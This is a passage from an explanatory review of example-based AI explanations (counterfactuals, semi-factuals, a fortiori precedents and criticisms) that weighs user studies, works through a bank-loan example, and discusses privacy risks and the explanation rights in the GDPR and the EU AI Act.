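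Doyle and colleagues suggested that the bronchiolitis decisions were more complex, so users could not easily see for themselves which decision each difference supported. This is plausible, since anybody can work out that a lighter drinker who stayed under the limit is a strong precedent, but it is harder to compare two sick infants on many measurements at once. However, they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and they revised the utility curves halfway through one test, which makes that test less independent of the method.

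The other early comparisons add little evidence for a fortiori precedents. The trial in which an expert preferred such a case eight times out of nine relied on one person's judgement. Cummins and Bridge's user test compared KLEOR's cases with those chosen by hand-set utilities, so it mainly showed that a designer could avoid drawing the utility curves. The tests support a fortiori cases in only one medical field, so they don't establish the general claim that such cases are more convincing than nearest neighbours.

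### Does a case from the other side help?

In a 2023 blood-alcohol experiment, Gates and colleagues expected the nearest unlike neighbour to help people judge a prediction, because it shows them a similar case that had the opposite outcome. Of the 110 people they recruited, 89 correctly completed all 12 trials. In each trial, a participant entered the details of a drinker's evening, received a prediction, and saw one of four explanations: the nearest neighbour alone, the nearest neighbour with a table of similarities, the same information in sentences, or the nearest neighbour and the nearest unlike neighbour.

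The participants rated each explanation on a five-point scale for how well it helped them assess the system, how convincing it was, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions. Adding the unlike neighbour to the nearest neighbour lowered the ratings, by about 0.3 points for both convincingness and trust. Neither the table nor the sentences did significantly better than the nearest neighbour alone, although both beat the version with the unlike neighbour on most measures. Doyle and colleagues had earlier found that an unlike neighbour had little effect overall but was useful when people thought the recommendation was wrong.

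The lower ratings don't necessarily mean that the explanation was worse. Gates and colleagues chose the 12 cases so that the system would get about half of them wrong, and didn't tell participants which ones. With a system that unreliable, a good explanation should reduce trust. Participants' ratings differed between correct and incorrect predictions, but the study doesn't report whether the unlike neighbour helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones. A participant who saw a nearly identical drinker on the other side of the limit and became less confident may have understood the system better than one who saw only a supporting case.

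A smaller test by Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) points the same way. They gave 12 people explanations that combined a similar case, a text describing how that case differed from the query, and a confidence value. When confidence was low, the system added a case with the other outcome. The researchers tentatively concluded that notes of caution damage users' confidence. A designer who wants high ratings therefore has a reason to leave out the cases that show a prediction is uncertain.

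Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) found a different effect of similar cases in their user studies of an image classifier, which had 184 participants. The explanations mainly affected how people thought about the classifier's mistakes. This fits the earlier example of the 6 read as a 0.

### Can people predict the system?

Asking people to predict a system's decisions is a stricter test than asking whether they trust it. The loan example shows how much each explanation could teach in principle. Suppose a reader knows only that the bank refused Q and that a higher score never counts against an applicant. Two whole-number scores from 0 to 10 give 121 possible applicants. The reader can infer that the bank would refuse the 20 who score no higher than Q on either feature.

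| Case shown in addition to Q | Decisions the reader can work out, of 121 |
|---|---|
| R1 (4,2), nearest like neighbour | 20 |
| R3 (0,9), furthest case with the same outcome | 26 |
| R2 (6,3), semi-factual | 28 |
| A1 (6,5), nearest unlike neighbour | 50 |
| Generated (7,3), counterfactual | 52 |
| R2 and (7,3) together | 60 |

R1 adds no decisions to those the reader can infer, R2 adds eight, and the counterfactuals add at least 30 because they give the reader the first information about whom the bank approves. Adding the semi-factual to the counterfactual is still useful, since together they show that the boundary for an applicant with Q's credit record lies between an income of 6 and 7. These numbers apply to a reader who makes every valid inference, which real people may not do.

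Warren, Keane and Byrne tested how much people learn from counterfactuals in an experiment with 127 participants, which Warren, Smyth and Keane describe in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*. A simulated app predicted whether a drinker was over the driving limit from five features: weight, gender, time spent drinking, units drunk and whether their stomach was full. Participants first guessed the app's answer for 40 drinkers. After each guess they saw the app's prediction with a counterfactual explanation, a causal explanation or no explanation, depending on their group. They then guessed the answer for 40 new drinkers, without explanations or feedback.

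People who had seen counterfactuals were more accurate than those who had seen no explanations, so counterfactuals can improve understanding and not only opinions. However, almost all the improvement between the two phases came from gender and stomach fullness, which are categorical features (they take one of a few distinct values). Accuracy did not improve for cases about weight, drinking time or units, which are continuous. Remembering that a full stomach can bring someone under the limit is easier than learning how much difference half an hour makes at each body weight.

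Summaries of the experiment differ from its original report on whether counterfactuals taught people more than causal explanations did. Gates and colleagues describe counterfactuals as slightly more effective at improving people's knowledge of the system, and Delaney and colleagues also say they had an advantage. In the original report, Warren, Keane and Byrne reported that counterfactuals produced no higher accuracy than causal explanations, although people found them more satisfying and trusted them more.

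The bank's income and credit scores are continuous, so an applicant may have trouble learning from "if your income score had been 7". Warren and colleagues suggest converting continuous differences into categories, because counterfactuals that naturally use categorical features are rare in many data sets. In later experiments, Warren, Byrne and Keane found that people predicted more accurately after such a conversion. For Q, the bank might report that a "high" income would have been enough. That is easier to remember, but it doesn't tell the applicant how many points they needed.

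Other experiments give mixed results. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lim and colleagues gave separate groups explanations that answered "why", "why not", "what if" or "how to". Every group did better than people with no explanation, but the counterfactual "why not" explanations did no better than the others. Warren and colleagues describe a study by Van der Waa and colleagues that used a simulated app to predict blood sugar. Neither rules that contrasted two outcomes nor examples improved people's performance compared with no explanation.

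Lage and colleagues asked people whether a recommendation would change if one input changed. People found these questions harder, took longer to answer them and made more mistakes. Warren and colleagues also cite this study as evidence against counterfactuals, but it tested how well people answer counterfactual questions, not how well they learn from counterfactual explanations. If people find it difficult to work out what would happen, that is a reason for a bank to tell its applicants the answer.

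Of these experiments, one by Dodge and colleagues, as Delaney and colleagues describe it, comes closest to directly comparing kinds of example. It compared case-based and counterfactual explanations with two explanations of the model as a whole, for both biased and unbiased classifiers. Counterfactuals affected people's responses most, although the set of materials was small. A large effect is useful if it helps people notice bias in the biased classifier, but it could be harmful if it also makes them suspect bias in the fair one.

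### Useful after a refusal, useful after an approval

None of those prediction tests included semi-factuals. Kenny and Huang compared them with counterfactuals in 2023, in what they called the first such user test in explainable AI. Fifteen people in the United States read about six loan applicants, three accepted by the bank and three refused. For each applicant, they rated a semi-factual and a counterfactual from 1 ("not useful") to 5 ("very useful").

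| Outcome of the application | Semi-factual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Refused | 2.60 | 4.53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Kenny and Huang averaged each person's ratings before running their tests, which is the right way to analyse repeated answers from the same people. In the printed questionnaire the semi-factual always comes first, but that order can't explain why the preference reversed between accepted and refused applicants.

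The wording helps to explain the reversal. In one semi-factual, an approved applicant named Kate learned that the bank would still accept her even if she wanted to borrow $2,841 instead of $932 and had more credit cards. In the counterfactual, she learned that she would have been refused with a 44-month loan and little in savings. The semi-factual describes something she might want, while the counterfactual is a warning about something she had not asked for. After a refusal, applicants can learn from the counterfactual how to get the loan, but from the semi-factual they learn only that some changes would not help.

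The loan example has the same asymmetry. Q would presumably rather hear that an income score of 7 leads to approval than that a score of 6 does not. A3, whom the bank approved with scores of (9,7), might like to know that an income score of 3 would still be enough, for instance if they plan to work fewer hours.

The experiment therefore supports matching the explanation to the outcome, but participants judged what a stranger would find useful and had no loan of their own at stake. Kenny and Huang acknowledge that they measured perceived usefulness and did not show that semi-factuals lead to better results. S-GEN generated the semi-factuals and DiCE the counterfactuals, so some of the difference may also reflect which features each program changed.

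Keane and Smyth limit counterfactuals to two feature differences, but Warren and colleagues cite user studies in which people preferred two or three. This preference conflicts with the arguments from memory and category learning, which suggest that a single change is always best. People may feel that a one-feature explanation leaves something out.

### The 2026 tests of elaborated semi-factuals

Aryal and Keane adapted Kenny and Huang's design for two studies of their Informative Semi-Factuals method, published in March 2026. Each study had 15 participants, who saw 32 loan applicants, half accepted and half refused. For each applicant, the participants chose which of two pieces of feedback was more useful to the customer.

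In the first study, people chose between a plain semi-factual and the same sentence with the hidden feature added. For example, an applicant might learn from the plain version that the bank would still have accepted her with a 55-month loan instead of a 6-month one, and the longer version would add "because your Amount is $2063". People chose the longer version 69% of the time after an acceptance and 80% of the time after a refusal.

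The second study left out the hidden features and compared semi-factuals the method rated good with ones it rated bad. Both versions changed the same key feature, but the good one changed it further. For example, an accepted applicant who was paying 1% of her income in instalments might learn that the bank would still accept her at 4% (the good version) or at 2.5% (the bad version). People chose the good version 69% of the time after an acceptance and 81% of the time after a refusal.

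Aryal and Keane report *p* < .0001 for both outcomes in the first study, but this probably overstates the evidence. They used a binomial test, which calculates how often a split this uneven would arise if every choice were a coin toss. Fifteen people each judged 16 accepted applicants, giving 240 choices, and the method section describes counting choices, so the test probably treated all 240 as independent. But one person's choices are related, because someone who likes longer answers will tend to pick them every time.

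If each person made the same choice every time, the 240 choices would contain no more information than 15. A preference of 69% would then correspond to about 10 people out of 15, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. They would produce a split at least as uneven as 80%, or 12 people out of 15, 3.5% of the time. People are unlikely to be that consistent, so the strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these figures and the published one. Averaging each person's choices first, as Kenny and Huang did with their ratings, would have avoided the problem.

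The forced choice is a more serious limitation. The informative version contained the whole plain version plus a reason, so participants lost nothing by choosing it. They could not answer that both were equally useful or that neither was. Aryal and Keane also had no comparison in which the added reason was irrelevant or false, so the study can't show whether people valued the hidden feature that the method had found or would have accepted any clause beginning with "because".

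For example, the 57-year-old applicant reads that the bank would refuse even a small loan because of her age. A participant might well find that more useful than no reason, but could not check whether it was true. The study therefore supports adding a reason to a semi-factual, but it provides no evidence that the method identifies the right one.

The result of the second study can be explained more simply by the visible difference in how far the two versions changed the key feature. A larger change is usually more informative. For example, if the bank would accept an applicant who pays 4% of her income, she can assume that it would also accept her at 2.5%. Aryal and Keane suggest instead that people may "know" at some level that another factor is at work, even when the explanation doesn't mention it. Whether or not they do, the result is good support for the view that semi-factuals should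 make large changes.

Neither study asked participants to predict another decision, so nobody knows whether the elaborated explanations improved their understanding, though they might have. If the bank told Q that an income score of 6 would not be enough, but would be with a credit record of 4, an ideal reader could work out 63 of the 121 decisions, more than from any row in the earlier table. The feedback in the study named the hidden feature and its current value, but not the value that would have changed the outcome, which shows a reader where the boundary is.

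### What people produce themselves

Delaney and colleagues instead asked people to make the explanations. In two user studies, people saw handwritten digits and simple drawings that an AI system had misclassified, and created their own counterfactual versions. People made larger edits than several algorithms did, including one based on Wachter and colleagues' search for the smallest change, and produced images that were closer to prototypes of the other class.

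This challenges the idea that the best counterfactual is always the closest one, at least for images, where the smallest change may be invisible. Someone who wants to explain why a badly written 6 is not a 0 will draw a clearer 6 rather than adjust a few pixels. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that rely more on prototypes. But the experiment only shows which counterfactuals people produce, and they might still learn more from a smaller change if they could see it. The loan example can't show whether close or prototypical counterfactuals are better, because A1 is both Q's nearest unlike neighbour and the prototype of the approved applicants.

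### The pilot study of criticisms

The evidence on criticisms is thin. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo ran a pilot study with four participants for their 2016 paper on MMD-critic. Participants looked at several groups of animal photographs, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and decided which group a new photograph belonged to. They did this with four kinds of display.

| Photographs shown for each group | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
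|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| Large unselected collection | 56% | 1.86 |

The study usefully measured what people could do rather than what they liked. Adding criticisms to the prototypes raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but people took about a third longer to answer. With only four participants and a standard deviation of 41 points for prototypes alone, that gain could easily be due to chance. Prototypes with criticisms beat a random selection by more than 30 points, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the criticisms. A larger replication would have to establish the criticisms' contribution before anyone could rely on it.

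Sorting typical photographs is also an indirect test of criticisms, because criticisms are meant to show what the prototypes miss. For a more direct test, the bank could show some staff only R1 and A1, show others R3 as well, and ask both groups to predict the model's decision on a new applicant with an income score of 1 and a credit record of 8. That applicant is closer to A1 than to R1, so staff who had seen only the prototypes might expect an approval. The model would refuse the loan. R3 is even closer to the applicant than A1 is, so staff who had also seen R3 would have a reason to expect the refusal.

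## Who needs which explanation, and when does it mislead them?

Staff who have to predict the bank's decisions may learn something from R3, but it doesn't help Q, who wants to know what would have changed the result. An approved applicant is more likely to ask how much worse their application could have been and still been approved. A doctor using a similar system asks whether its advice is safe to follow, and a developer or auditor asks where the typical cases are a poor guide or the model fails. These questions call for different kinds of cases, and every kind can mislead the person who asked.

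### After a refusal and after an approval

Kenny and Huang argue that counterfactuals suit bad outcomes and semi-factuals suit good ones. They say research on explanation had looked almost entirely at how to turn a bad outcome into a good one, and most work on semi-factuals had copied it by explaining refusals. They start from a good outcome instead. If a bank has approved a home loan but the customer would prefer to make a smaller down-payment, the bank could say, "Even if you halve your down-payment, we will still accept your application." Banks have little reason to volunteer this, because larger down-payments reduce their risk, so Kenny and Huang think such explanations would make lending fairer.

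Kenny and Huang's small user study supported the match, although neither kind of explanation contains more information than the other. Telling A3, whom the bank approved with scores of (9,7), that an income score of 2 would have led to a refusal puts the boundary in the same place, in whole points, as saying that a score of 3 would still be enough. McGrath and colleagues, whom Kenny and Huang cite, had proposed the first kind of sentence to show successful applicants by how much they had succeeded, but only the second describes something A3 might choose to do.

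### Gain and the cost of recourse

Methods for recourse look for the change that costs the applicant least. For people who already have what they asked for, Kenny and Huang replace cost with gain, which is how much a person stands to benefit from the explanation. In slightly simplified notation, if *x* is the person's present situation and *a* is an action, then

$$C(x,a)=-P\bigl(\delta(x,\theta)\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad G(x,a)=P\bigl(\delta(x,\theta')\bigr)$$

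*C* is the cost and *G* is the gain. θ is the situation the action directly produces, and θ′ is the situation after the action has also affected other features. The function δ lists the differences from *x* feature by feature, and *P* converts them into a payoff for this person. Getting from θ to θ′ requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others.

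Suppose A3 wants to work fewer hours, and loses one point of credit record for every two points of income score given up. Giving up four points of income moves A3 from (9,7) to (5,7), and the resulting loss of two credit points then moves A3 to (5,5). The sum is 10, so the bank still approves the loan. If A3 values each income point given up at 1, for the free time, and each lost credit point at −1, the payoff is 4 for the action alone but 2 for the whole result. If the bank ignored the link between income and credit and said that an income score of 3 would be enough, A3 could act on that, end up at (3,4), and lose the loan.

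Gain can be positive or negative, and someone has to define which changes count as positive for each person, since one applicant would welcome longer hours and another would not. Kenny and Huang's tests simplify this by measuring gain as the distance between the starting point and the semi-factual. Every change then counts as a benefit unless the list of permitted actions rules it out. Their causal tests add up the absolute differences, which would give A3 a gain of 6 because the two lost credit points would count as a benefit. On a data set of adult incomes, their measured gain rose from 0.055 to 0.063 once they took causal links into account, and they conclude that considering causality is beneficial. However, the links move people further from where they started, which need not leave them better off.

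Kenny and Huang also write that starting from a good outcome removes the danger of manipulating people into accepting a bad one, but the explanation can still mislead in other ways. In one of their examples, a customer learns that they could triple their loan, but the model's approval only means that the bank would lend the money, not that the customer could comfortably repay it. In another, a patient learns that they could halve their dose of a drug and remain at low risk of a disease. Kenny and Huang hope to counter over-prescription, but in a hospital's records the patients on half the dose may have been healthier to begin with. If the model had learned this pattern, its semi-factual could persuade a sicker patient to take too little.

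### Should a refused applicant see a semi-factual?

Kenny and Huang object to semi-factuals after a refusal because it is debatable whether they tell the applicant anything useful, and because they make the situation seem hopeless. The first objection is too strong. R4 has scores of (2,0), and the bank would refuse R4 even with an income score of 9. This is useful to an applicant who was about to spend years seeking promotions, because it suggests working on the credit record instead. Aryal and Keane defend their $10,000 example in the same way. The applicant at least learns that the bank considers them a risk even for a much smaller sum, so there is little point in negotiating the amount.

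The second objection is harder to answer. In their 2023 survey, Aryal and Keane themselves say that semi-factuals convince people of the status quo and dissuade them from questioning outcomes. The experimental evidence for this is indirect, but the loan example shows how it could happen. Q hears that an income score of 6 would not be enough, wrongly concludes that income makes no difference, and gives up one point short of approval. The bank's explanation was true, but it may have discouraged Q from complaining.

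The harm is greater if the decision was wrong. Suppose Q's credit record is 3 only because a clerk entered somebody else's missed payments. The counterfactual "If your credit record had been 6, we would have approved the loan" gives Q a reason to check the record, while the semi-factual "Even if your income score were 6, we would still refuse you" draws Q's attention to the income score, which is correct. After a refusal, a bank should therefore always give a counterfactual, and add a semi-factual only when it rules out something the applicant is likely to try.

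### Clinicians

When a system advises a hospital to discharge a patient, the semi-factual is an earlier patient who was sent home despite having a higher temperature. Aryal and Keane (2023) give another example, in which a trainee reading X-rays learns that a tumour would need surgery even if it were half the size. Such cases show that the patient is not close to the point where the advice would change, which is a large part of what a clinician means by "safe".

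A stored outcome may record only what earlier doctors decided. If a feverish patient went home and returned two days later in an ambulance, the case base may still list the outcome as "discharged", and the system could still cite that patient as a strong precedent. A precedent shows that a decision was safe only if the case base also records what happened afterwards. An a fortiori case is also chosen to support the system's recommendation, so a clinician who wants to test the recommendation should also see a similar patient whom doctors admitted.

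Kenny and Huang describe work by Artelt and Hammer, who used semi-factuals to explain why a system makes no prediction when its certainty is too low. Suppose the bank's model passed every applicant with a total from 9 to 11 to a loan officer, including R2, whose scores of (6,3) sum to 9. A semi-factual would show that the officer would still have to decide if R2's income score were 8, and a counterfactual would show that the model would make a prediction if it were 9. A doctor could use both kinds of explanation to judge which further test might settle a diagnosis and which would leave it open.

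### Developers and auditors

Developers usually ask about many cases at once, and criticisms suit such questions best. Yampolsky and colleagues, who work at the asset manager BlackRock, tried them on investment funds. They plotted the funds using the random forest's measure of similarity and saw three main clusters, one for each category, with a prototype at the centre of each. One group of large-growth funds lay closer to the other two clusters than to its own, and the criticism picked out that group. An analyst could start there and check whether the funds are in the wrong category or the category is too broad. Yampolsky and colleagues do not say which was the case. The example is encouraging, but it shows only that a criticism can find an anomaly already visible on a plot.

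Semi-factuals can help developers debug programs. Kenny and Huang mention that Lu and colleagues used them, with a person checking the results, to deal with spurious patterns in text classifiers. A spurious pattern is a feature that happens to accompany a label in the training data but is unrelated to it. For example, if a program sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, replacing the director's name should not change its answer, so the altered review should be a semi-factual. If the answer changes, the altered review is a counterfactual, and the developer has found that the program relies on the name.

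A developer could test a reward model in the same way. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, and the developer then pads the worse one with empty sentences. The better answer should still score higher. If the padded answer now scores higher, the reward model is rewarding length, and training with it would probably produce long-winded answers.

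An auditor also has to consider that the bank may choose which explanations to show. Popoola and Sheppard state that methods which explain a model after the fact cannot certify that its reasoning is fair. They cite demonstrations in which researchers deliberately hid a model's discrimination behind innocent-looking explanations, a practice known as fairwashing. They also imagine two loan applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. The model approves both, so the outcomes look fair, but it penalises one more heavily for debt.

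Counterfactuals and semi-factuals can still expose this fault, provided the auditor can run the model. The auditor could raise both applicants' debt until the model refuses each of them, then compare the two amounts. A difference would prove that the model treats the two people differently. No difference would prove much less, because the fault might affect other applicants. The auditor should therefore choose the cases to test rather than rely on the bank's selection.

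### Advice that stops being true

Suppose Q spends a year raising their income score to 7, and in the meantime the bank raises its cut-off from 10 to 11. The counterfactual was correct when Q received it, but the bank refuses the loan again. Artelt and colleagues describe a stricter definition that guards against this. If *c* is the change to the query, *y*′ the desired outcome and *H* a set of models that the bank might plausibly use in future, it asks for

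$$\min_{c}\;\text{cost}(c)\quad\text{such that}\quad h'(x+c)=y'\;\text{ for every }h'\in H$$

If the cut-off could rise as high as 12, Q would need an income score of 9, which is an increase of five points instead of three. If the cut-off never moved, Q would not have needed the extra two points. It would be fairer for the bank to bear the risk by promising to apply its present model to anyone who follows its advice within a year.

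Approved customers face a similar problem. Kenny and Huang point out that somebody who triples their loan may need six months to find a house, and may get another credit card before then. Their method, S-GEN, therefore requires that cases close to the semi-factual also receive the good outcome. In their causal tests, 87% of its suggestions kept the good outcome after small changes. For two recourse methods they adapted to produce semi-factuals, the figures were 54% and 7%, although the second was not designed to be robust.

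Advice can also fail when the model stays the same. For example, Q might take on debt to raise their income and damage their credit record. A causal model would predict the damage, but Artelt and colleagues note that such models are often unknown, so somebody has to estimate them from data or build them with experts. Kenny and Huang concede that having one is not always realistic. A simpler precaution is to state the condition: "We would approve the loan if your income score rose to 7 and your credit record stayed at 3." The bank can say this without knowing how income affects credit, and Q can see that they should watch their credit record too.

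### Exceptions mistaken for errors

A developer who sees R3 labelled as a criticism may decide that the record is faulty and delete it. If R3 correctly describes a retired person who has always paid their bills, deleting it removes the only case of its kind. Suppose the bank gave each new applicant the outcome of the nearest stored case. An applicant with scores of (1,8) would match R3, at a distance of 1.4, and the bank would refuse them. Without R3, the nearest case would be A2, at a distance of 3, and the bank would approve them, treating somebody with almost no income like a customer with four times as much.

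In another data set, a deletion could just as easily turn approvals into refusals. Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that explanations are already worse for demographic minorities, and deleting the cases of unusual minority members would leave even fewer cases for explaining decisions about those groups.

The opposite mistake is to keep a blank income field as a real zero. If the original file shows that the record is wrong, the developer should correct it. If the record is right, the bank can add R3 to the prototypes so that one of them represents similar applicants.

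### Other people's data

Retrieved cases are persuasive because they are real, but this also means they can reveal private information about real people. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies of the conflict between explanation and privacy. In one, Goethals and colleagues showed that counterfactuals taken from the training data can leak private attributes through what they call an explanation linkage attack. Removing names may not prevent this. If the bank's files also listed age, postcode and occupation, an applicant shown A1 might recognise a neighbour and learn the neighbour's credit record.

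Unusual people are the easiest to recognise. Allana and colleagues report that outliers are especially exposed when an explanation shows the training cases that most influenced a prediction. Criticisms probably carry the same risk, because many towns would have only one person like R3. A bank should therefore show criticisms only to staff who already have permission to see the files.

Generated cases avoid showing anybody's record, but according to the review, they can be less plausible and take longer to compute. They can also leak private information. Pawelczyk and colleagues used the distance between a person and their counterfactual to infer whether that person was in the training data. For a bank's model, this might reveal only that somebody once applied for a loan, but for a model trained on patients with a particular disease, it would reveal a diagnosis.

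Generated counterfactuals can also reveal the model. Q's two one-feature counterfactuals, (4,6) and (7,3), both lie exactly on the decision boundary. A competitor who knew that the boundary was a straight line could draw it through those two points and copy the bank's model perfectly. Copying a real model would take many more queries, but counterfactuals would still help reveal its boundary, which is a reason not to give applicants a long list of diverse ones. The bank also risks fraud, because a list of changes that would lead to approval is useful to somebody who intends to lie about them.

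The bank can reduce the risk to its customers by describing Q instead of the stored case. "Even if your income score were 6, we would still refuse you" relies on R2 without mentioning it. The applicant loses the reassurance of a real precedent and has to trust the bank's account of its model. This seems acceptable for a loan applicant, who could not have checked R2's file anyway. It is less suitable for a hospital doctor, who may be entitled to read the earlier patient's notes and would learn more from them.

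### What EU law requires

Two EU laws give people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in a case where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. It added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is what a counterfactual provides.

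The newer law, the AI Act, gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* sets out. The deployer must provide the explanation. In the loan example, this is the bank, even if another company built the model. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* notes. Unlike the GDPR's provision, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. But it applies only to decisions that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

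Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, but it may have little practical effect yet. Its right to an explanation depends on a system being classified as high-risk. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, now apply only from 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules without amending Article 86.

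The same regulation also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new date from the Act, unless a system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that has used the same model for years could therefore argue that Article 86 does not yet bind it, and may not for a long time. The GDPR still applies to that bank, because the amended Act leaves GDPR rights unaffected. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect in 2028.

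Of the three kinds, a counterfactual comes closest to satisfying both laws. Under the GDPR, it may be enough if it describes the model accurately and the applicant can understand it. Under Article 86, the bank would also need to explain at least whether the model made the decision or only advised a loan officer, which "if your income score had been 7" leaves out. A counterfactual that changes one feature may also omit another main element of the decision, so for Q the bank should mention both income and credit record.

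A semi-factual is unlikely to be enough on its own after a refusal, because it doesn't show what would have led to a different result. It could still help explain the main elements of the decision, particularly if it identifies the feature that prevented approval. Article 86 would rarely apply after an approval, since few people consider an approval harmful. The people for whom Kenny and Huang designed their semi-factuals therefore have little claim to one under the Act. The GDPR's wording doesn't depend on whether the result was good or bad, but it doesn't guarantee advice on getting a better deal.

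A criticism cannot satisfy either right, because it does not explain an individual decision. It could help the company that built the model meet a different duty in the AI Act, to examine the training data for bias. That duty is among those postponed to December 2027.

Neither law requires the counterfactual with the smallest possible change, which is fortunate because finding it can take impractically long for some models. Artelt and colleagues warn that such computational limits could affect whether future laws on explanation are workable. A regulator could reasonably ask for a counterfactual that is correct, short and possible to act on. The bank can check the first two by running its model and counting the changes, but to check the third it has to know something about the applicant.

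### The three kinds compared

The risk to privacy is not in the table because it affects all three kinds whenever the explanation is a real stored case.

| Kind | Question | Main user | Defined relative to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the result? | Refused applicant | The query | The advice fails because the model changes or one feature affects another |
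| Semi-factual | How much could change without affecting the result? | Accepted applicant or clinician | The query | It persuades somebody to accept a bad decision |
| Criticism | Which cases do the typical examples fail to represent? | Developer or auditor | A set of prototypes | Somebody mistakes a valid minority case for an error |
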